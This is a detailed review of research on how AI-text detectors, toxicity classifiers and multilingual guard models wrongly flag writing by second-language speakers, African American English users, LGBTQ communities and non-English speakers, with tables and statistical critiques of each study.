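The same edits shifted detectors' results in opposite directions, and heavier editing generally produced larger shifts. The paper gives two sets of figures for these changes, which differ by up to about four points but agree on the direction for the four detectors with sizeable shifts. The absolute levels are less reliable than the changes, because Park and colleagues put 13 very different scores on one scale and used a single threshold. Four of the detectors flagged nearly every manuscript. The test included no commercial products, and one author works for the editing company.

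Liang and colleagues saw fewer flags after making essays sound more native, but their revisions differed from the editing behind the rise for Fast-DetectGPT. ChatGPT replaced common words with richer ones, which made the text harder to predict. An editor mostly corrects grammar and smooths awkward phrasing, which should make it easier to predict. Smirnov found the same effect with small grammar corrections, which raised a trained detector's AI score for learners' essays by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the rise for writing that was already fluent. A learner's errors can therefore make this kind of detector less likely to flag an essay, while a limited vocabulary makes a flag more likely.

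The writers most at risk in Smirnov's tests were fluent native speakers with a formal style. At its default threshold, one trained detector flagged 70 percent of the student essays by these writers and 33.5 percent of New York Times articles. At a threshold set to catch 90 percent of machine text, it flagged almost no learner or dialect text. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. The detector flagged 40 percent of the formal essays at one setting and 5.5 percent at another. Still, Smirnov disagrees with Liang and colleagues about which group is most at risk, though they agree on the cause.

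### Larger and newer comparisons

In the largest study of English learners' essays, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 public detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag learners' essays, but the effect of being a learner was both statistically significant and substantial for only four.

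The biggest gaps came from poor detectors:

| Detector | AUC | How much higher learners scored on average |
|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.477 | 0.180 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | 0.135 |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 |
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 |

Two of the three detectors with the largest gaps did worse than chance at ranking human and machine essays. Desklib, the most accurate detector, barely distinguished learners from other students.

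That reassuring result may depend on the threshold. Stowe and colleagues tuned each threshold on similar essays so that false positives and misses were equally common. A school would want far fewer false positives than misses. Basu and colleagues ran Desklib at its default threshold on essays from one of the same collections and report a recall of 0.77 for learners and 0.85 for other students. They used only human texts and don't clearly define recall for them, so their figures can't be converted into false positive rates, but they suggest that the gap between the two groups can reappear.

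Stowe and colleagues also found that several detectors flagged non-White learners more often than everyone else, while only one did so for White learners. There were 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones, so the test was much less able to find a gap for the White group. The detectors that flagged boys more often than everyone else outnumbered those that did so for girls. Several detectors also flagged better-off students more often than poorer ones.

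The most useful evidence on a current commercial detector comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). They ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants answered largely the same questions, in 250 to 500 words each. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores.

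These groups are much better matched than those in the study by Liang and colleagues, which included GPTZero among its seven detectors. The new study found almost no false positives, too few to show much about how they divide between groups, so it doesn't prove that the gap is zero. Applicants to a selective programme also write better English than most learners. The company gave the researchers free access to the detector, but the researchers chose the essays and ran the comparison themselves.

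Other independent tests also find low false positive rates for commercial products, though they don't separate writers by first language. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 to test three commercial detectors and an open one based on the language model RoBERTa.

| Genre | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
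|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 51.8% |
| Blogs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| News | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| Novels | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Résumés | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% |

These rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre on the same passages they tested. But tests at the products' own settings give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, used each detector's default verdict on 495 human-written passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 percent, The Decoder reports. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

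Keeping false positives low means missing some AI text. In the same study, how often Pangram missed a rewritten abstract depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten it. This fits Smirnov's argument that a detector can't both catch text from unfamiliar models and avoid flagging formal human prose. Across 56 detectors, those that did better at one tended to do worse at the other. Commercial detectors may seem to do both because companies can retrain them on text from new models and on more human writing, and can set a threshold that lowers false positives but misses more AI text.

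### AI editing, autistic writers and translations

Second-language writers may now face a different problem, because many people use AI to correct their English. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged no original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After light AI editing of abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. These flags are correct at a journal that bans any use of AI, but at one that allows AI help with language, they are false positives and could lead to accusations against honest authors.

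This could produce a gap between groups even if a detector treats their unaided writing the same. In the latest admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3 percent of international applicants and 38.6 percent of domestic ones. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that an AI has rewritten, so some of the flagged applicants may have written their own essays and then had an AI polish them, which the programme also banned.

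There is much less evidence on autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 posts from autism forums and general forums on Reddit. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts from the autism forums and 1.5 percent of the others. When Chambers and Kelley cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four or five extra flags per thousand posts.

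The posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average, so predictability doesn't explain the difference. Topic might explain it, because only one set of forums is about autism. Chambers and Kelley also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The detector was built for GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current products, and whether those flag autistic writers more often is still unknown.

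There is almost no evidence on how often detectors flag human translations as AI-written. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 studies of detectors and found none that estimated false positive rates for both formal and translated Russian prose.

### Short texts, lists and templates

Turnitin doesn't score submissions under 300 words. The company introduced that minimum after testing its detector on 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT and finding too many false positives among the short ones. It then compared native and second-language writers, using up to 2,000 texts for each combination of group and length. Above 300 words, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Between 150 and 300 words, it was larger, and false positives were significantly above the company's 1 percent target.

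Turnitin overstates its result for longer texts when it presents it as showing that the detector is not biased. With 2,000 texts in each group, false positive rates of 1.0 percent for one group and 1.5 percent for the other would usually not differ significantly, even though the second group would face 50 percent more false accusations. The pattern by length is more informative, and simple statistics can explain it.

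Perplexity depends on the average surprise (−log p) of a text's words. Surprise varies a lot from word to word, so an average over a few words is unreliable. If each word's surprise varied independently with standard deviation s, the average over T words would have standard deviation s/√T, so a text would need to be four times as long to halve the noise.

Suppose s is 2.5 and a detector flags any text with an average surprise below 2.6, which is a perplexity of about 13.5. The table shows the share of texts the detector would flag for three human writers with different long-run averages.

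| Length | Writer averaging 3.0 (perplexity 20) | Writer averaging 2.8 (perplexity 16) | Writer averaging 2.5 (perplexity 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 13% | 29% | 61% |
| 100 words | 5.5% | 21% | 66% |
| 400 words | 0.07% | 5.5% | 79% |

For the first two writers, more text means fewer false positives and a smaller gap in percentage points, as Turnitin found. For the third, more text means more false positives, because that writer's normal style falls on the AI side of the threshold and a longer sample reflects that style more reliably. A minimum length reduces noise, but it can't protect someone who always writes predictably. Words in real text are not independent, so length probably helps less than it does in this model.

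Current commercial detectors handle short text better than one might expect from the model. The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test averaged about 80 words, and the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.5 and 2.4 percent of them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's performance largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words, but they judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages that short.

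Detectors can wrongly flag templates and lists, even long ones, because the writer chose few of the words. For example, a 300-word form letter might contain 200 words of boilerplate with an average surprise of 1.5 and 100 of the writer's own words with an average of 3.0. The overall average is 2.0, well below the threshold above, although the writer's own part would usually pass. The conventional parts of academic papers may be flagged for a similar reason. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a 2023 study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because they are formal and formulaic.

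Results again depend heavily on the choice of detector. The RoBERTa detector flagged 69 percent of résumés, which are among the most formulaic kinds of everyday writing, while the three commercial products flagged almost none. Formatting can also affect the result. When Kirichenko removed emphasis markers from documents without changing the words, the software separated headings from prose differently, and a confident verdict of machine authorship changed to human.

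### What a comparison of groups leaves open

Comparing groups has one clear advantage over rewriting texts in a laboratory because it uses real writing. Learners' essays contain the mixture of errors, safe vocabulary and memorised phrases that a detector will process in a classroom. If a school's detector flags 3 percent of learners' essays and 1 percent of everyone else's, a learner's essay is three times as likely to be flagged, whatever the cause.

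The cause is much harder to establish, because topic, task and skill differ along with the group. Statistical adjustment helps only partly. Stowe and colleagues adjusted for length and perplexity when they estimated the effect of being a learner, but low perplexity may be what gets learners flagged, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. The unadjusted gaps in the table above include that part, but also any effects of differences in length and skill.

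Changing the assignment alone can change a detector's score. Kirichenko had language models write Russian texts on the same subjects and changed only the wording of the assignment. The scores from all four detection methods shifted, three towards human and one towards machine. The result may not hold for human writers, but if it does, a class given a rigid essay plan could get more false positives than a class without one, even if the students in both share a native language.

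## Labelled corpora: dialect and in-group speech in toxicity classifiers

Text written before ChatGPT is almost certainly human, but a tweet's date doesn't show whether it is harmless. Researchers who study toxicity classifiers therefore mostly rely on labels from human annotators, who may misread a dialect in the same way as the classifier.

Much of this research began with two 2019 studies of African American English (AAE), a group of English varieties with their own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Many but not all Black Americans use AAE, as do some people who aren't Black.

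### The 2019 studies

Both studies inferred dialect with a model that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. The model used US census data and the locations of millions of tweets to learn which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates how much of a tweet's language is associated with each group.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets and tested it on tweets held out from training. The first collection, from 2017, has 24,783 tweets found with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech terms. Annotators labelled them as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets that annotators labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The table compares AAE tweets with "white-aligned" tweets,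 whose language the dialect model associates with white Americans. Each percentage is a share of the tweets that annotators had put in a different category.

| Classifier error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection: wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 collection: wrongly classed as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 collection: wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
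| 2018 collection: wrongly classed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers made far more false positives on AAE tweets, but they also missed less of what annotators had found objectionable. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to treat AAE itself as a sign of offence, and that a shortage of AAE in the training data was not the only cause. The labels encouraged this, because annotators were more likely to have called a tweet in the 2017 collection offensive the more AAE it contained (a correlation of 0.42).

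Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection was right about 94.3 percent of AAE tweets but only 87.5 percent of white-aligned tweets, presumably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier did the same.

The 46.3 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because the test set had only about 840 tweets, across all dialects, that annotators had not labelled offensive. Some of those were labelled hate speech, and classing them as offensive is a mistake about severity rather than a false alarm on a harmless tweet.

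In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simpler classifiers on five collections, using counts of words and short phrases. The collections included the two that Sap and colleagues used, one of which Davidson had helped create. They then ran the classifiers on ordinary tweets by people whose language was consistently typical of Black or white Americans, according to the same dialect model.

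| Training collection and category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2017 collection: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2018 collection: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck and colleagues: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the percentages are shares of all tweets, not false positive rates. But we can calculate how much actual abuse would have to differ between the two groups to explain the gap. If the classifier trained on the 2018 collection caught every abusive tweet and had a false positive rate of 8 percent in both groups, nearly 11 percent of the black-aligned tweets and none of the white-aligned ones would have to be abusive. The collection's creators estimated that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets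 are abusive, depending on the type of abuse, so a difference in real abuse is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The 2017 collection also creates a problem for the hypothesis that false positives rise with distance from the training data. Davidson and colleagues report that AAE is over-represented in it because some of the Hatebase search terms are common among AAE speakers. The classifier's training data therefore included plenty of AAE, but most of it was labelled "offensive", and examples of harmless AAE were lacking.

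### What annotators knew and believed

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew more about them. They used 1,351 tweets in various dialects and collected five judgements of each tweet under three conditions. Some annotators saw only the tweet, others also saw its inferred dialect, and others saw the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, the shares who answered "yes" were:

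| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on how offensive annotators themselves found the tweets. Because they were the same tweets in every condition, differences in topic or wording can't explain the result.

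Besides the dialect label, annotators were told that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE, so some may simply have followed the hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that labels for AAE depend on what annotators are told, but not that the lower numbers are correct, because nobody established which of the tweets were really harmless.

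There is only modest evidence that annotators' prejudices explain the bias against African American English (AAE) in toxicity labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also rated AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Scores on the scale were not significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts.

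In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swearing or slurs. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of AAE in either study, so hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to change the labels. Hiring activists may not be enough either, since a classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on a collection labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists still classed black-aligned tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3 against 1.2 percent).

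### Vocabulary or grammar

African American English differs from standard American English in grammar, spelling and vocabulary, and its speakers casually use some words that others find offensive. Davidson and colleagues looked at two such words in tweets. The variant of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25 percent of black-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones, while "bitch" appeared in 1.7 and 0.5 percent, respectively.

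The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled practically every tweet containing either word as offensive or hateful, in both groups. Among tweets with the n-word variant, it labelled more of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech (64.5 percent) than the black-aligned ones (57.8 percent). A monitor that flags both categories would therefore flag the two groups at nearly the same rate when every tweet contains the word.

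But these two words can't explain the whole difference in ordinary tweets. The classifier flagged 22.2 percent of black-aligned tweets and 8.4 percent of white-aligned ones, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points. The two words appeared in at most 4 percent of black-aligned tweets, so they account for at most 4 points of the gap. Other words or other features of AAE must account for the rest.

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two newer classifiers on the same 2017 and 2018 collections and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of the tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

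| Category | Original tweets | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| 2017 collection: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 collection: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| 2018 collection: hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly had a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten tweets by hand, only 78 percent had both lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and also found fewer flags after replacement, but the results depended heavily on the replacement words.

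The evidence on grammar is weaker. Harris and colleagues listed phrases from four grammatical categories and measured how often the classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled tweets containing them as offensive. It labelled 28.5 percent of all the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 28.3 percent of those with auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), 27.9 percent of those with markers such as the habitual "be" in "he be working", 28.7 percent of those with words such as "ain't", and 25.4 percent of those with constructions such as double negatives. Only 138 tweets fell into the last category.

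AAE grammar could still draw extra flags despite these similar rates. Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, many of which probably had AAE grammar that wasn't on their list. If every AAE tweet drew extra flags for its grammar, the four rates could still be the same. Testing for this effect requires standard English versions of the same tweets, a comparison they recommend for future work.

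Some evidence suggests that swearing isn't the only cause. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six tools on tweets, video captions and interviews, and counted expressions from a dictionary of AAE. Utterances with more of these expressions tended to get higher toxicity scores, and leaving out utterances with swear words didn't significantly change the results. In a statistical model of Perspective's scores for tweets, the effect of swearing was nearly four times that of AAE expressions, but both were significant. This is compatible with what Harris and colleagues found, because swearing can raise scores a lot while other features of AAE raise the scores of texts without swearing.

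The dictionary is a crude measure of dialect. The mainstream tweets contained 1.04 of its expressions on average and the AAE tweets only 1.49, so many of the "AAE expressions" must be words that everyone uses. A pair of sentences from the same paper is easier to interpret. Respelling "I can't forget you" as "Cant fuhgit you" raised Perspective's score from 0.04 to 0.24 and the score of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, from 0.03 to 0.76. Neither sentence contains a swear word, although a classifier may treat "fuhgit" as a disguised one.

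Grammar does matter for at least one other kind of dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how strongly six language models preferred standard English continuations of a text, including when the text itself was in AAE. Using word lists adapted from Harris and colleagues, it found the strongest preference where the text had features such as "ain't nobody". This is a reason to test the effect of grammar on toxicity classifiers, but it isn't evidence about them, because a preference for one wording over another is not a judgement about harm.

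### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them and say it with affection or pride. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite by Röttger and colleagues, pairs such uses with hateful ones. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful. According to Sabadin and colleagues, two fine-tuned language models and two commercial moderation services wrongly flagged between about 60 and 82 percent of the harmless uses, and the commercial services did worst.

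Unlike most of the results for tweets, these are false positive rates on sentences that experts wrote to be clearly harmless. The rates are extreme by design because every sentence contains a slur, so they don't measure how often a monitor would flag an ordinary message by a gay or Black user. "We fought hard for queer rights" is standard English. The systems failed on it because "queer" has two meanings, not because the sentence's style was far from their training data.

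In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange partly to prepare each other for real hostility. They ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

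The comparison combines two different errors. A drag queen's account may score too high because the service classifies affectionate insults as abuse, and a white nationalist's account may score too low because it promotes racism in polite language. The comparison also uses scores for whole accounts, so it doesn't give a false positive rate for either group. It does show that scores based on rude wording can rank people in nearly the opposite order from the harm they do.

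### Higher scores and more false positives

One dialect can have a higher average toxicity score than another without having more false positives. Suppose every harmless tweet in the first dialect scores 0.28, while in the second, 85 percent score 0 and 15 percent score 0.99. The first dialect's average is nearly twice the second's, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of the first dialect's tweets and 15 percent of the second's.

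In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English ones, sorted by the same dialect model as in the 2019 studies. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. Ghimire describes the AAE tweets as 1.8 times as toxic, though 1.9 is closer. The average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE as for standard English, but still only 0.046.

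Most of the AAE tweets had low toxicity scores, with a median of about 0.05, but a minority with high scores pulled up the average. Unlike in the invented example, these high scores led to more flags, and toxic-bert flagged more AAE tweets than standard English ones at every threshold between the two extremes. Ghimire calls the shares of tweets flagged false positive rates, but nobody had checked that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The test confirms that an open classifier still available in 2025 treats the two sets differently. It doesn't show how current products behave, because toxic-bert's developers recommend a newer model.

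The effect of a score difference depends on the monitor's threshold. In tests by Resende and colleagues, the top fifth of Perspective's scores began at about 0.25 for tweets without AAE expressions and 0.55 for tweets with at least one. That is a large difference for any monitor with a threshold in this range. For video captions, the differences were much less visible at a threshold of 0.55.

Even a small average difference in toxicity scores can raise a strict monitor's false positive rate. When Sap and colleagues ran Perspective on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the correlation between its toxicity score and being African American was only 0.042. But a given difference in scores produces a smaller correlation when one group is much smaller than the other. If African Americans wrote a tenth of the tweets, 0.042 would correspond to a difference of about 0.14 standard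 deviations. With normally distributed scores, that would raise a false positive rate of 1 percent to about 1.4 percent.

### Machine-made dialect

Other dialects have received much less attention than AAE. The widest test, *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), examined 16 disinformation detectors, which classify texts as real or fake. It used a program with 189 grammatical rules to rewrite texts from nine existing datasets in 50 English dialects. For example, "We need to do this" became "We are needing to do this".

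On human-written texts, the rewriting lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 1.4 to 3.6 percent. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false positives + misses)

F1 falls when a detector misses more fake stories or wrongly flags more real ones, so a lower F1 on dialect text doesn't establish that dialect raises false positives. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 fake stories and wrongly flags 5 of 100 real ones, which gives an F1 of 95 percent. Five more misses would lower it to 92.3 percent, and five more false positives to 92.7 percent. With more misses, readers of the dialect would see more disinformation, while with more false positives, its writers would see more of their true stories labelled fake.

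The results by dialect also don't fit a simple effect of distance from standard American English. Maltese English, Australian vernacular and the English of south-east England caused some of the largest drops, while Ghanaian English had little effect. Lucas and colleagues attribute the large drops to dialects with many unusual features, but elsewhere they describe the English of south-east England as close to standard American English.

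Rule-based dialect may also be a poor substitute for real dialect. The program changes mostly grammar, so it leaves out much of the spelling and slang that seem to affect toxicity classifiers most. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns, citing two earlier papers, that synthetic AAE understates the effects of real AAE. But bad rewriting could also overstate them. One of Lucas and colleagues' examples of Welsh English, "How can She in antivirus software develop malware to exploit vulnerabilities?", isn't natural in any dialect. A detector may fail on such a sentence because it is nonsense, not because of the dialect.

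One way around this is to translate real dialect into standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used a language model to translate 17,479 tweets, and three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the translations. In 91.3 percent of those cases, all three agreed on whether the translation had kept the meaning. A toxicity classifier's scores on the two versions could then be compared directly, provided the translations kept any insults in the originals.

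### Objections to the tweet studies

Classifiers trained on these collections flag harmless AAE tweets more often than harmless white-aligned ones, and this is the finding that withstands criticism best. The claim that AAE's form alone causes the difference is much less certain.

One objection is that inferred dialect is only a proxy for who wrote a tweet. Using it may also be circular, as Davidson and colleagues point out, because the dialect model may rely on some of the same words that the classifiers associate with abuse. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem by also using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their race. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0 percent of being offensive, and tweets by white people 13.5 percent. This gap was much smaller than the one found with inferred dialect in a different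 set of tweets, where the averages were 38.7 and 18.5 percent. Some of the reduction is to be expected, since Black authors often write in standard English. Because these are average probabilities, they are more direct evidence of a difference in scores than of a difference in false positives.

Another explanation is that the groups write about different things. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the 2018 collection by topic and found that some topics were both unusually associated with AAE and unusually likely to be labelled "abusive". This seriously weakens the claim that style is the cause. But a harmless tweet removed because of its topic is still a false positive, and the person who wrote it is no better off than if grammar had been the reason.

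The labels cast doubt on every false positive rate measured on these collections, and they may make the gap look too small. Suppose 100 AAE tweets are truly harmless, annotators wrongly label 30 of them offensive, and the classifier learns to agree. Those 30 count as correct detections. If the classifier also flags 46 percent of the other 70, the measured false positive rate is 46 percent, but the true one is about 62 percent. Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and miss an insult that only AAE speakers would recognise, in which case some apparent false positives are correct flags. The annotation experiment suggests over-labelling is more common, since annotators who learned more about the tweets called fewer of them offensive. Settling the question would take a set of tweets that AAE speakers had labelled for both dialect and harm, which Harris and colleagues were still calling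 for in 2022.

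## Multilingual test suites: guard models on translated and non-English text

Studies of dialect rarely have test messages that the dialect's speakers wrote or labelled, but such test sets exist for hate speech in several major languages. HateCheck covers English, and Multilingual HateCheck (2022) adds ten languages with cases that native speakers wrote or checked.

Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on both suites: a keyword list, the toxicity classifier whose typical scores differ so much between French and Portuguese, and three guard models. The guard models were PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion (0.6B) and 8 billion (8B).

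### Hate without hateful words

The test used harmless contrast cases, which are the lookalikes of hate described earlier, and implicit hate, which contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Each language has about 900 harmless contrast cases and 140 cases of implicit hate, though in most languages the guard models were tested on only a sample of the harmless ones.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC |
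|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

Qwen3Guard 8B has its lowest false positive rate in Hindi because it can't read the text and passes most of it. It flags 22.9 percent of hateful Hindi messages and 19.9 percent of harmless ones, so a flag gives almost no information about whether a message is hateful. In English, it flags 91.4 percent of hateful messages and 26.2 percent of harmless ones.

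PolyGuard also barely distinguishes hateful from harmless messages in this text, but it flags most of both, with 60.0 percent of the hateful messages and 56.7 percent of the harmless ones flagged. The two guards seem to have different defaults for text they can't classify reliably. An evaluation that reported only false positives would make PolyGuard look harsh to Hindi speakers and the other guard look fair, even though both are close to guessing.

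Multilingual HateCheck writes Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do online, and native speakers can read it. Individual native speakers labeled the messages with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases labeled correctly). The toxicity classifier also did better on Hindi than the guards. It missed only 18.6 percent of the implicit hate, and its AUC of 0.64 was its best in any language, though it flagged 57.7 percent of the harmless messages.

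PolyGuard's results in Arabic look more like the effect of scarce training data than of a simple score shift, which would have increased one kind of error and reduced the other. PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate than in any other language except Hindi. But Arabic and Hindi are both among its 17 training languages, so including a language in the training data is evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

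A larger model didn't solve the problem. From the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the average AUC in the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

The languages therefore differed mostly in how much hate the guards missed. For the two larger guards, the differences in false positives were no larger than chance would produce, so the gap between 26.2 and 19.9 percent may not be real. The overall level of false positives also depends on how Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is counted. Sabadin and colleagues counted it as a pass. If they had counted it as a flag, the 0.6B version would have flagged between 78 and 85 percent of harmless cases in ten languages and 68 percent in Hindi.

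The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot, and a hateful remark doesn't request anything. HaloGuard's developers left a toxicity benchmark out of their evaluation for this reason. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a guard for requests should give an insult a score near zero. The absolute error rates are therefore a poor guide to how the guards perform in a chatbot. But the mismatch doesn't easily explain why Qwen3Guard 8B missed nine times as much hate in Hindi as in English, since the task was the same in both.

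The test has other weaknesses. The implicit hate in each language comes from only about 20 sentence templates. Native speakers wrote the cases separately for each language instead of translating one set, so some languages may have harder cases. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and they argue for the kind of approach it uses. But they used public test cases and open systems, and they make no claim about how well Tuteliq's products work.

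### The shortcut from script to label

HaloGuard had the opposite problem in Hindi and flagged far too much harmless text. Its developers had already dealt with one cause of such errors. In an early design, they translated only the harmful half of their English training examples, so every Chinese example was harmful. The model could label all of them correctly by treating Chinese characters as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

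The developers responded by translating harmful requests into 46 languages together with matching harmless ones on the same topics. Chinese characters then appeared under both labels, and the model could no longer use them as a shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports the following results for the finished guard, which comes in a 0.8B and a 4B version:

| Language group | 0.8B: harmless flagged | 0.8B: harmful missed | 4B: harmless flagged | Harmful share of the group's data |
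|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 45.4% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 28.7% |

The test set, PolyGuardPrompts, consists mostly of human-checked machine translations of English prompts. It covers 17 languages, of which only Hindi is Indic and only Thai is Southeast Asian, and the report's overall averages are consistent with each of these two groups containing one language. The 68.5 percent Indic figure therefore applies only to Hindi, and the 62.7 percent Southeast Asian figure only to Thai.

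The rate for Hindi is about three times the English rate of 22.1 percent on the same benchmark. A guard that flags two-thirds of harmless Hindi requests would be useless to most Hindi speakers. The report's text compares the non-English rates with 4.3 percent for English, which makes the Hindi rate look 16 times as high, but the 4.3 percent comes from seven other benchmarks with different prompts.

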